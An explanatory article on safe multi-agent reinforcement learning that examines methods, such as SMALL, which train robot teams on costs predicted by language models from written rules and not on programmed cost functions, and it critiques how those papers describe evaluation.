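# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning without ground-truth costs: what it gains and what it risks

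## Cost functions and constraints in teams of learning agents

In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, vehicles or programs) learn by trial and error to do a task together while keeping to rules, such as a ban on collisions. The usual methods depend on a cost function, a piece of code that assigns a number to each situation and the agents' actions in it. The number is above zero when the agents break a rule. Writing that code takes expertise, and since 2024 some researchers have tried to do without it. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed SMALL, a method that trains agents on costs that language models predict from the text of a rule. It is easiest to see what such a method gives up by looking first at the ordinary case, where somebody has programmed the cost.

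Reinforcement learning trains an agent using rewards. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy, now usually a neural network, to increase the total reward over time.

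Suppose two wheeled robots share a floor. Each has to reach a target, stay out of certain blue zones, and avoid colliding with the other robot, which here means coming within one metre of it. This example slightly simplifies a simulated task in the later edition of the SMALL paper, which Wang, Fang and colleagues published under the same title at the AAAI conference in 2026. In their task, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, so a robot loses less by getting there sooner. A run, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and a new target appears whenever a robot reaches the old one.

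When two robots learn together, what happens to one depends on what the other does, and each robot's surroundings change as the other's policy changes, so safety becomes a property of the pair. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. Similarly, two robots can each plan a path that avoids every blue zone and still meet head-on in the gap between the zones.

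One could try to handle all this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a robot breaks a rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid in which an agent receives 10 for reaching an end cell and −1 for a collision. The penalty cannot rule out collisions during training, because the agents have to try unsafe moves to learn that they are penalised. These values also let an agent make up for a collision by reaching the end cell, for a total reward of 9. A penalty of −5 or −50 might work better, but it is hard to know beforehand which value will reduce collisions to an acceptable number. Safe reinforcement learning therefore usually keeps the rule separate from the reward and lets people state directly how much violation they will accept.

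### The constrained Markov game

The constrained Markov game does this for several agents. It consists of a set of agents; the possible states s (the positions and velocities of both robots, the layout of the zones); the joint actions a, with one action for each robot; the probabilities of moving from one state to the next; and a distribution of starting states. A reward function R(s, a) scores the team's progress, and a cost function C(s, a) scores its violations. The definition also includes a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later steps count for less, and a budget d.

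A joint policy π, meaning the policies of both robots taken together, then has an expected reward and an expected cost:

J_r(π) = E[ R(s_0, a_0) + γ R(s_1, a_1) + γ² R(s_2, a_2) + … ] = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(π) = E[ C(s_0, a_0) + γ C(s_1, a_1) + γ² C(s_2, a_2) + … ] = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

Both sums run over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, given chance in the starting positions, the movements and the policy itself. The aim is to

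maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Wang and colleagues use one cost function for the whole team. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own cost functions and limits. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) also uses a shared cost, because when several robots carry a load together and it hits an obstacle, the crash is hard to attribute to any one of them.

Suppose each step that a robot spends in a blue zone has a cost of 1, and γ is 0.99. A violation at the start adds 1 to the discounted cost, one at step 100 adds 0.37, and one at step 500 adds less than 0.01, so late violations add little to the total. A robot that stays in a blue zone for an entire run of 1,000 steps accumulates a discounted cost of about 100. If that happens in one run out of twenty and the other nineteen have no violations, the expected cost is 5, which meets a budget of 5.

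So the budget limits the average. It does not promise that every run, or any particular run, will be safe, and a person standing in the blue zone in the twentieth run gets no benefit from the other nineteen. Experiments that count clean runs can look quite different from those that report average cost. Zheng and colleagues had three simulated robots push a package around obstacles to a goal, and tested MAPPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe learning algorithm. With one obstacle in the way, 33.4% of its test runs passed without any contact between package and obstacle; with three obstacles the share was 21.2%. The same kind of algorithm without any cost term managed 10.4% and 2.6%. Training on cost clearly helped, and most runs still contained a violation. (Whether the policies were within their budgets is a separate matter, which these percentages cannot settle.)

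According to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, many algorithms for constrained problems of this kind are safe only once training has converged, and may break the constraints while they learn. This does no harm in a simulator, but two real robots could dent their casings many times before they learn to stay within the cost budget. Vignola and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, safety in every training episode, but it concerns expected cost, so an individual episode could still exceed the budget.

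### The Lagrange multiplier

Most training methods cannot handle "maximise this, subject to that" directly. The Lagrangian method turns it into a single objective with an adjustable weight λ on cost, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The policy should maximize L, while λ, which cannot be negative, should minimize it. Gu and colleagues explain why this recovers the original problem. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the best one. If a policy is within budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains.

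In practice training alternates small steps. It improves the policy a little under the present λ, measures the cost over a batch of runs, and then updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

where η is a step size. Say that λ stands at 0.5, the two robots have run up an average cost of 20, the budget is 5 and the step size is 0.01. Then the new λ is 0.5 + 0.01 × (20 − 5) = 0.65.

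This small change in λ can reverse a decision. Suppose a shortcut through the corner of a blue zone gains a robot 1.2 in reward and costs 2. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is worth 1.2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, so training reinforces it. At λ = 0.65 it is worth −0.1, so training discourages it. λ rises by another 0.15 at each update if the cost stays at 20, and falls by 0.03 at each update once the cost drops to 2. The robots' caution thus depends on a feedback loop that is only as reliable as its measurements of cost.

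Now suppose the true cost is still 20, but the code that checks the blue zones misses most violations and reports 4. The update gives 0.5 + 0.01 × (4 − 5) = 0.49, so the weight on cost falls when it should rise. The shortcut would still be worth taking even if the faulty check counted its cost, which it probably does not. If the reported cost stays at 4, λ reaches zero after fifty updates. The robots then train for reward alone, at four times the permitted cost, while the logged cost stays within the budget. If instead the true cost is 4 and the code reports 20, λ rises to 0.65 and keeps rising, and the robots learn to avoid floor that they were free to use. The update rule cannot correct either error, because the reported cost is its only evidence about violations.

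### Where costs come from, and what "ground truth" means

Normally a programmer writes the cost. A simulator holds the exact coordinates of everything in it, so one line of code can express the rule about blue zones by setting the cost to 1 if the robot is less than one metre from a zone and 0 otherwise. A second line does the same for the distance between the robots.

In the standard test suites, people define what counts as a cost. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of simulated tasks for single robots and for teams, a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar, knocks a vase or crosses a boundary wall. For tasks about speed, the suite computes the cost from the robot's velocity in the plane, as √(v_x² + v_y²). *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same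 speed formula and also includes tasks in which entering predefined regions incurs cost. People also choose the budget. *Safe CoR* (2024), which uses an older suite called Safety Gym, sets it at 0.025 for a goal-reaching task and 0.02 for a button-pressing task.

The ground-truth cost is the output of the function that people have agreed to treat as the correct statement of the constraint, usually the one programmed into the simulator. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues apply the term to a function that returns 1 if an agent has violated the written rule and 0 if it has not. Their agents receive the text of the rule but have no access to the function.

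The phrase "ground-truth cost" suggests more certainty than it should. The one-metre test is one person's interpretation of another person's instruction, "Stay out of the blue zones." If the test measures from the robot's centre rather than its edge, a wide robot can have a wheel in the zone while the cost is zero. The test also treats grazing a zone for one step as exactly half as bad as grazing it for two, which may not match the hazard. If the zone marks spilled acid, the first contact does the damage, whereas with a radiation source the time spent there matters.

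*SafeDiSTL* turns one rule, that the package must never collide with an obstacle, into two different cost functions. For the existing algorithms, Zheng and colleagues set the cost at each step to the depth of the overlap between the package and the obstacle. For their own method, they counted only increases in the worst overlap so far. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 2, 4 and 1 centimetres on three successive steps, the first function gives a total of 7 and the second a total of 4, ignoring discounting, while a yes-or-no test at each step would give 3. All three functions detect the violation but measure its severity differently, so they can rank two imperfect policies differently. This run would also exceed a budget of 5 under the first function but not under the other two.

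Ground truth still has uses. A programmed test is exact about what it tests, it gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read the code. But a check against it shows only agreement with the code, and only people can judge whether the code matches what they meant. Wang and colleagues call hand-crafted cost functions "error-prone", especially where rules depend on context or change often.

### Standard methods

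Four families of methods recur in this field, and all start from a formal statement of the rule. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian (also written MAPPO-Lagrange), both from Gu and colleagues, use a numerical cost during training. Shields and barrier functions intervene directly in the agents' actions, and Wang and colleagues mention them as a possible addition to predicted costs.

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) updates the agents one at a time. For each agent, it searches for the policy change that most improves the team's reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close enough to the old one for the estimates to remain valid. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure never lowers the expected reward and satisfies the constraints at every iteration. The neural-network version uses approximations and samples instead of exact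 quantities, so it can produce a policy that exceeds the limit. When that happens, it uses the next step only to reduce cost.

MACPO's results have varied a good deal. On Gu and colleagues' own simulated robots, it reduced costs to about zero. In Zheng and colleagues' package task, it never reached the goal, and with one obstacle it avoided contact in only 9.1% of runs, about the same as the algorithm with no safety term. Zheng and colleagues were testing MACPO as a baseline against their own method, on a single task, so this is weak evidence about MACPO in general. It does show that a trained network can behave very differently from the ideal procedure covered by a proof.

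MAPPO-Lagrangian applies the multiplier described earlier to MAPPO, a common algorithm for training teams. It needs less computation than MACPO and is easier to implement, but according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it does not guarantee that hard constraints are met. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, both methods reached near-zero cost, though MAPPO-Lagrangian was less steady early on and generally earned higher reward.

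A shield sits between the agents and the environment and replaces an unsafe joint action before it is carried out. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build one from a safety rule written in temporal logic ("it is always the case that the agents are not in the same cell") and a coarse model of the environment. They compute in advance which joint actions keep the agents in states from which they can stay safe. If one agent stands still and its neighbour is about to step into the same cell, the shield changes the step to "stay" and gives the neighbour a penalty so that it also learns. This protects the agents during and after training, provided the coarse model is right. The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the researchers also divide the work among several smaller shields.

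Barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. An engineer writes a function h of the state that is zero or above exactly when the state is safe, and a filter then makes the smallest correction to each action that keeps h from going negative. For two robots that brake cooperatively, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, require that

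closing speed ≤ √( 2 × combined maximum acceleration × (distance − safe distance) ).

With a safe distance of one metre and robots that can each brake at 1 m/s², two robots that are two metres apart may approach each other at up to 2 m/s. At 1.25 metres the limit is 1 m/s, and at one metre it is zero. Each robot can apply such a condition using only local information. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) learns the barrier functions and proves that the whole team is safe if every agent satisfies its own local conditions. It still defines a safe state as one in which a certain distance stays above a fixed threshold. If the engineer sets that threshold at half a metre when the people on the floor need one metre, the proof will still be correct, but the filter will enforce only half a metre.

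## What it means to do without ground-truth costs

The programmed test for the blue zones has three possible uses. During training, it supplies the learning signal, so when it detects a violation, λ rises and the policy changes. While the trained robots are running, they can use its output to make decisions. Afterwards, people can use it to assess whether the robots were safe. A researcher who claims to do without ground-truth costs may be referring to any of these uses.

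The live input is the least familiar of them, because many trained policies don't need it. A policy trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian, for instance, doesn't need anyone to compute a cost after training. But some rules refer to the past. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) collected several thousand written rules for simulated agents, including one that allows an agent to walk on lava up to five times. An agent can follow that rule only if something counts its steps on lava as it moves. A shield also needs a live check of every joint action.

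Anyone can check whether a method uses true costs as a learning signal or a live input by reading its algorithm. Giving up true costs as a measure of safety, however, is a claim about what people can know. Even with better training, somebody has to compare a team's behaviour with the rule to find out whether the team is safe, using some means other than the predictor that trained it.

### The wording of the claim

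Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained single agents on costs that language models predicted from written rules. They write in the abstract that the method works without ground-truth costs "at any stage of training or evaluation", but in their list of contributions they claim this only for training. Two of the researchers, Ziyan Wang and Yali Du, also worked on SMALL. In the 2024 preprint on SMALL, Wang and colleagues reused the broader claim almost word for word, writing that SMALL needs no ground-truth cost "under any circumstances for training or evaluation".

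Both groups still scored their agents with programmed counts of violations. Lou and colleagues define an episode's ground-truth cost as the number of times the agent violated the rule, and compare methods on that number. They also report the share of true violations their predictor caught, which requires knowing the true violations. In an appendix to the SMALL preprint, Wang and colleagues say they coded the rules about collisions and blue hazards into the simulator for evaluation.

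The claim is still true if "evaluation" means running the trained agent in test episodes. In both methods, the policy then receives only its observation and a numerical representation of the rule, so it no longer needs a cost as input. But if "evaluation" means measuring how safe the agent is, the claim is wrong, because every safety result in the two papers relies on a programmed count.

Wang and colleagues removed the ambiguity in the 2026 edition, where they write that SMALL needs no explicit ground-truth signal "for constraint enforcement during training", that the true counts are "used exclusively for offline evaluation", and that the agents never receive them. SMALL therefore does without ground-truth costs as a learning signal and as a live input, but still uses them as a measure. This wording describes the old experiments better than the earlier wording did. It also includes a small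 qualification, that the true counts serve for evaluation "when available in the environment". The end of this section covers the case where they are not available.

Even a programmed measure may cover less than the written rule. Under the preprint's rules for the robot task, robots must avoid blue circles and each other. In the main text, Wang and colleagues say the cost metric for this task counts contacts with hazards, but their appendix also describes a cost for collisions. If the main text is right, two robots could have collided repeatedly away from any hazards and still had a perfect safety score. The 2026 edition lists both kinds of cost.

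### What takes the place of a programmed cost

Agents trained without a programmed cost need another source of information about the rule. In several methods, researchers still use true violations earlier, when they train the predictor.

According to Lou and colleagues, *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2020) needed ground-truth costs to train a constraint checker, a model that predicts whether an agent has violated a written rule. Yang and colleagues add that the method turned the checker's predictions into negative rewards, which brings back the problem of choosing the size of a penalty. Such a checker could save work if it also handles rules or wordings outside its training data, but someone must first label violations of the rules it learns from.

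Yang and colleagues had a model predict which things in view the rule forbids. In their grid world, the agent sees a window of 7 by 7 cells. A network called the constraint interpreter reads the rule and marks each cell in the window with a 1 if it probably contains something forbidden, such as lava, and with a 0 otherwise. A second network predicts from the rule's text how many visits are allowed. The policy network receives both predictions and a running tally, which is the number of violations so far minus the predicted limit. If the limit is five, the tally is −2 after three steps on lava and 1 after six. In the test phase, the tally still updates as the agent moves, but it uses the interpreter's predictions instead of true costs. If the interpreter misses two of the six steps, the tally is −1 and the policy treats lava as still allowed.

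This method used true costs in training, although later papers describe it as free of them. Lou and colleagues write that it did not require true costs, the SMALL preprint makes the same claim, and in the 2026 edition Wang and colleagues say that the interpreter learned "without explicit supervision". In the original paper, Yang and colleagues first let an agent wander at random and recorded its violations. From these records and the specification of the cost, they built the correct mask for each observation and trained the interpreter to reproduce it. They trained the other network on the true limits. Predicted costs replaced true ones only in the next stage, when the policy learned. In their conclusion, they name training the interpreter without explicit labels as future work.

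The learning signal has two parts, one for the agents and one for the predictor. Yang and colleagues removed true costs from the agents' training but kept them in the predictor's. Anyone who wants to use such a method on a new kind of hazard may therefore have to produce a new set of labels first.

Lou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues went further and trained neither part on violations. In both methods, a hand-written program called a descriptor turns the agent's observation into a short text. A language model then converts this text and the written rule into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. In Lou and colleagues' method, the predicted cost is 1 if the similarity of the two embeddings exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues' method, SMALL, also uses a language model to judge whether the agent has broken the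 rule. Both groups fine-tuned the embedding model on sets of rules, using labels for whether two rules forbid the same thing, which a person can supply without watching a robot.

True costs could still enter through the choice of threshold. Lou and colleagues used 0.4 in a grid world and 0.55 in a robot task, and the obvious way to choose such a value is to test a few against known violations. The descriptor also does part of what a cost function would do. In SMALL's grid world, for example, it reports that the agent is standing on a lava tile, using the same exact positions that a programmed cost would use. It doesn't indicate which hazard the current rule forbids, so the language models supply that information.

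*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses rules about whole sequences of events, such as a ban on touching lava after walking through water. A predictor that looks at one moment at a time cannot tell whether the agent has already walked through water. The paper's method, TTCT (Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator), learns from pairs that match the text of a rule with a trajectory, the record of a run up to the step where the agent breaks that rule. Training moves the embeddings of matching trajectories and rules closer together and moves the others apart. The predicted cost is 1 when the embedding of the run so far is close enough to that of the rule. Otherwise, another component assigns a smaller cost to steps that bring a violation nearer, such as touching lava when the rule forbids stepping on grass afterwards.

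Dong and colleagues' TTCT replaces the manually designed cost function as the source of costs for the policy, but the researchers still used information about true violations in at least two other places. First, each matching pair of a run and a text in effect labels the run as violating the rule in the text. The researchers collected the runs from a randomly acting agent, and a program wrote the texts from templates. Second, when they tested the predictor, they set its threshold at the value that best separated violations from permitted behaviour, which requires knowing which behaviour was a violation.

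Ground truth may also have entered training through the way episodes ended. For each of their more than 200 rules, Dong and colleagues wrote a function that checks for violations and, when it finds one, returns a cost of 1 and ends the episode. They state that they did not use these functions when training agents on predicted costs, but they do not make clear whether an episode still ended at a true violation. If it did, the agent lost any reward it could have collected in the remaining steps, so it could learn from true violations through the reward without ever receiving a true cost.

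### Learning a rule from those who keep it

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a rule from demonstrations by agents who already obey it, without labelled violations or text. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and the lower bridge is the shorter way. The expert takes the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge. An agent that compares the expert's route with the higher-reward route can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

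According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the usual algorithm first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the constraints inferred so far. It then compares the policy's runs with the expert demonstrations and adds a constraint where the policy goes but the experts do not. It repeats both steps until the policy behaves like the experts.

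The inference rests on a model of how experts choose. Anwar and colleagues assume that

P(route) = exp(β × reward of the route) / Z

for any route that breaks no constraint, and that P is zero for a route that breaks one. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all permitted routes, so that the probabilities add up to one, and β expresses how reliably the expert picks the better route. Suppose the lower bridge is worth 10, the upper bridge 7, and β is 1. Without any ban, the expert would take the upper bridge with probability e⁷ / (e¹⁰ + e⁷), or about 0.047. Three demonstrations in a row would all use it about once in 9,400 cases. If there is a ban on the lower bridge, the same three demonstrations are certain, so a ban is by far the better explanation.

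With more complicated surroundings, one cannot try out every possible ban. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a network ζ(s, a) that gives a number near 1 if action a is permitted in state s and near 0 if it is not. They adjust the network in the direction

average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's own runs,

where ∇ stands for the change in the network's parameters that would increase log ζ fastest. This raises ζ where the experts go and lowers it where only the learner goes. Where both go equally often, the two terms cancel. The cost for training the policy is then 1 − ζ.

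Demonstrations are stronger evidence of a ban when the experts had more to gain by breaking it. If the upper bridge is worth 9.9 instead of 7, three experts in a row would choose it about one time in nine even without a ban, so their choices are weak evidence of one. Experts would hardly ever take a third bridge that led away from the goal and was worth 0, whether or not the rules allowed it, so their routes cannot reveal a ban on it. Anwar and colleagues also add a term that favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, which makes the network more likely to treat such a bridge as permitted. They report that the learned constraints carry over to agents with different rewards, but this can hold only for constraints that the original reward gave the experts some reason to break.

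The method also depends on knowing the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. An expert may avoid the lower bridge because of a rule, or because the view from the upper one is better. Most methods assume the reward is known, though some try to infer both the reward and the constraints.

Some versions handle several agents and, according to Liu and colleagues, infer shared or individual constraints depending on the agents involved. This adds another ambiguity. If two robots are never in the same corridor together, there may be a rule against it, or one of them may have had no errand there.

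This learning process never uses a true cost. Its information about the rule comes from the choice of demonstrators, and somebody has to vouch that they followed it. If an expert occasionally crosses a blue zone, the update raises ζ there too, and the method learns to allow the crossing.

| Source of information | Input | How the method obtains a cost | Where true violations enter |
|---|---|---|---|
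| Labelled violations (Prakash and colleagues) | Written rules and examples of behaviour with ground-truth costs | A trained checker predicts whether the agent broke the rule | In training the checker |
| Forbidden things in view (Yang and colleagues) | Written rule and observation | An interpreter marks forbidden cells and predicts how many visits the rule allows | In training the interpreter, and in scoring |
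| Written rules (Lou and colleagues; SMALL) | Written rule and a text describing the observation | Similarity of the two texts; SMALL adds a yes-or-no verdict from a language model | In scoring, and possibly in setting thresholds |
| Texts paired with runs (Dong and colleagues) | Written rule and the record of the run so far | Cost of 1 if run and rule match closely, a smaller cost otherwise | In the pairs and the threshold; possibly in ending episodes |
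| Demonstrations (Anwar and colleagues) | Runs by agents that keep the rule, and a known reward | A network learns which actions the experts avoid despite the reward | No cost values in learning, but people must vouch for the experts |

### A building with no violation counter

Suppose a company puts three delivery robots in an office building and instructs them to stay off freshly mopped floors. The wet areas change every day, and no computer stores their coordinates. Nobody has programmed a violation counter, and doing so would take more than one line of code.

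SMALL could in principle provide a learning signal here. Somebody would have to build a descriptor that turns the robots' camera images into sentences such as "wet floor one metre ahead". Wang and colleagues call their own hand-written descriptor brittle when the sensors change, and suggest replacing it with a learned model that can work from images. Once trained, the robots would run on their observations and the rule alone, so neither training nor operation would require a counter to supply ground-truth costs.

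After a month, the manager asks how often the robots have driven over wet floors. The log of predicted costs shows four violations. The true number could be four, but it could also be much higher or lower, and rerunning the same predictor on the same month would repeat its mistakes. In the published experiments, the researchers could count the true violations because the simulator had a programmed cost, which they withheld from the agents. This is a sensible way to test a predictor, but it means that all the reported safety figures for SMALL come from environments where a programmed cost was available.

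The manager can still get an answer from people. Cleaners can report tyre marks, and someone can watch recordings of a few dozen trips and note each time a robot drives onto a wet floor. If the company agrees to treat that person's verdict as the correct reading of the rule, the verdict is ground truth, although it is slow to obtain and covers only a sample of trips. True costs then exist even without a counter, but they are harder to collect.

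Yang et al. and Dong et al. collected violations by letting an agent act at random, which is harmless in a simulator. In the same office building, this would send robots at random across wet floors and past people. Demonstrations look more practical, since staff could steer the robots for a few weeks without breaking the rule. But the resulting cost, 1 − ζ, is also a prediction, so it would not answer the manager's question.

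A company that labels real violations to train a checker can hold back some of the labels and use them later to score the robots. A company that chose SMALL to avoid labelling would have no such labels, so it would have to watch recordings before it could tell the manager how often the robots cross a wet floor.

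## How a language model turns a written rule into a cost

SMALL predicts a cost for each robot at every time step from the similarity of two embeddings and a language model's yes-or-no answer. The cost is a score based on the similarity if the answer is yes, and zero otherwise. For the first embedding, a language model shortens the written rule, and an encoder model then turns the shortened text into numbers.

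### From the rule to an embedding

At the start of each episode, SMALL picks a rule from a list. In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues list 86 rules for the robot task. The first 50 are plain, such as "Do not enter zones marked by blue circles." The other 36 are more like riddles. For example, "Keep away from the mirrors of the heavens" refers to the same blue circles. In one rule for the grid world, the agent has magic shoes for lava and meadow, "But you cannot swim", which bans water without naming it.

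A language model first rewrites the rule, because a riddle would be hard to compare with a description of a robot's surroundings. The preprint suggests GPT-3.5 for this. In the 2026 edition, the prompt specifies one clear sentence with uniform vocabulary, in line with templates that describe what the agents can observe and do. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to reach the target "without collision and avoid those circles", which becomes "Avoid the collisions; Avoid the Blue Hazard Zone". The user didn't call the circles blue or hazardous, so the model presumably took those details from the templates. The model interprets the rule as well as shortening it, so if it takes "the mirrors of the heavens" literally, the embedding will represent a ban on mirrors.

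The encoder is a version of BERT, a language model that represents texts instead of writing them. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is their cosine similarity,

cos(E_1, E_2) = (E_1 · E_2) / (|E_1| |E_2|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune the encoder on triplets of rules. The preprint gives this example:

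- l_1: "Robots must steer clear of any blue circles in the area."
- l_2: "Avoid all objects that resemble blue circular shapes."
- l_3: "Be careful not to collide with other robots!"

The first two rules forbid the same thing and the third forbids something else. Fine-tuning minimises the triplet loss over n such triplets,

L_tri = (1/n) Σ max(0, α + D(E_l1, E_l2) − D(E_l1, E_l3)),

where D is a distance that shrinks as cosine similarity grows, such as 1 − cos, and α is a margin. The loss is zero once l_3 is farther from l_1 than l_2 is, by at least α. Suppose α is 0.5, and before fine-tuning l_1 has a similarity of 0.7 to l_2 and 0.6 to l_3 (invented numbers). The distances are 0.3 and 0.4, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.4. If fine-tuning moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.3, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.1, the loss is zero, and this triplet no longer changes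 the encoder.

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues sampled 30 triplets and ran the fine-tuning for 95 rounds, using a different set of rules from the one they later trained the robots on. All three texts in a triplet are rules, so the encoder learns that two bans on blue circles belong together, but during fine-tuning it never sees a ban next to a sentence about a robot. The predicted cost depends on comparing a ban with such a sentence, and for this the encoder has to rely on what it learned earlier from general text.

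### From sensor readings to sentences

In the grid world, the descriptor uses one of four templates, depending on whether the agent is on a safe tile, on a hazard tile, next to a hazard tile, or next to a ball it has to collect. If the agent steps into water, the text is "Agent is on a water tile. Hazard detected!"

The robot task needs more work because each robot observes a long list of numbers. A program first translates the numbers into a full textual description. The descriptor then picks out the obstacles and their positions relative to the robot, and lists them in short entries such as "Hazard Zones: 3m in North". According to Wang and colleagues, dropping the irrelevant details brings the description closer in meaning to the rule, which makes comparing the two more informative.

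The wording of the templates can conflict with the rule. In the grid world, lava, water and grass are all hazard tiles, whatever the current rule allows. An agent allowed to walk on lava still gets a text that ends in "Hazard detected!", and the language model that judges violations has to disregard that phrase to judge correctly.

### The verdict and the score

The judging model receives the rule, one agent's current description, and a question asking whether that agent has violated any of the constraints. It must answer "Yes" or "No", which sets a flag v to 1 or 0, respectively. An episode with two robots and 1,000 steps takes 2,000 such queries. In the preprint, the prompt contains the rule as the human wrote it, so the judging model apparently receives riddles in their original wording, not the condensed version.

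The judge also has to interpret the rule as a distance. The programmed count in the robot task registers a violation when the edge of the robot is less than one metre from the centre of a blue hazard, but the rule "steer clear" gives no distance. If the description puts a hazard 0.8 metres to the north, the programmed count registers a violation, while a reasonable reader could decide either way whether the robot broke the rule.

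In 2024 the suggested judge was Llama3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. In the 2026 edition it is Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth as many. Wang and colleagues don't explain the change, though a smaller model would need much less compute for the thousands of queries in each episode. The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. The table of results with one component removed at a time has the same figures in both editions, apart from rounding. Those figures were published before the Qwen3 models came out in 2025, so they probably reflect the older judge.

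The 2026 edition combines the verdict with the embeddings in the formula

ĉ = v · max(0, dist(E_l, E_o)),

where ĉ is the predicted cost for one robot at one time step, E_l is the embedding of the rule, and E_o is the embedding of the robot's description. The name "dist" is confusing, because this quantity is larger when the two texts are *more* similar. In the preprint, the same symbol also stood for the distance in the triplet loss, which has to do the opposite. Taken literally, with cosine similarity in both places, the loss would have pulled apart the two rules about blue circles. Wang and colleagues later gave the two quantities different names and described the one in the cost formula as a "monotone transformation" of cosine similarity, without specifying which.

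The simplest way to turn a cosine similarity into a cost is to use the similarity itself. Another is to rescale it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 by computing (cos + 1)/2. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) does this with the similarity between camera images and descriptions of a crash, which it uses alongside the true cost. If two flagged violations have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, the first method makes one cost eight times the other. Rescaling gives costs of 0.9 and 0.55, a ratio of about 1.6. A flagged violation with a similarity of −0.05 has a cost of 0 under the first method and 0.475 under the second.

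The cost of a violation depends on how the rule is worded. A programmed function would typically assign a cost of 1 to each step in a blue zone. If SMALL assigns 0.7 to the same step, a budget of 5 allows about seven violations, ignoring discounting. If rewording the rule lowered the similarity to 0.5, the same budget would allow ten. The budget is therefore no longer a count of violations, and a user would need to know the rule's typical score to set it.

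### One time step for two robots

Suppose the rule forbids blue zones, robot A is inside one, and robot B is three metres from the nearest one. All the numbers in this table are invented, and dist is the cosine similarity.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Blue hazard zone, 0 m | Blue hazard zone, 3 m to the north |
| Similarity to the rule | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Has this robot broken the rule? | Yes (v = 1) | No (v = 0) |
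| Predicted cost | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 × 0.6 = 0 |

Robot B's description also mentions a blue zone, so it is fairly similar to the rule, and the robot's cost is zero only because of the verdict. The team's predicted cost for this step is the sum of the robots' costs, 0.8.

SMALL passes these costs to one of two standard algorithms for training teams, MAPPO or HAPPO. Both extend PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. PPO limits each change so that one batch of experience cannot move the policy far. MAPPO uses information about the whole team during training, but each agent acts on its own afterwards. HAPPO is designed for agents with different policies.

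With predicted costs, the training objective is

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π), where J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t Σ_i ĉ_t^i ],

and the inner sum runs over the robots i. This is the Lagrangian method from the ordinary case, with ĉ in place of the programmed cost.

To tell whether an action was better than expected, the algorithm trains a value function, a network that forecasts the future reward from a given state. SMALL trains a second one, V_c, which forecasts the discounted predicted cost that a robot will accumulate from state s onwards. Gu and colleagues also define cost value functions for each agent in MAPPO-Lagrangian, but with costs from the environment. In SMALL, V_c also takes the embedding of the rule as input, because the rule can change between episodes and a state that is harmless under one rule may be costly under another. The policy receives the embedding for the same reason.

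Training adjusts V_c to reduce the square of its forecasting error,

δ_c = ĉ_t + γ V_c(s_{t+1}, E_l) − V_c(s_t, E_l).

The first two terms are the cost just received plus the new forecast, and the last term is the old forecast. A positive δ_c means the step led to a higher cost than expected, so δ_c can also serve as a simple estimate of how bad the robot's action was.

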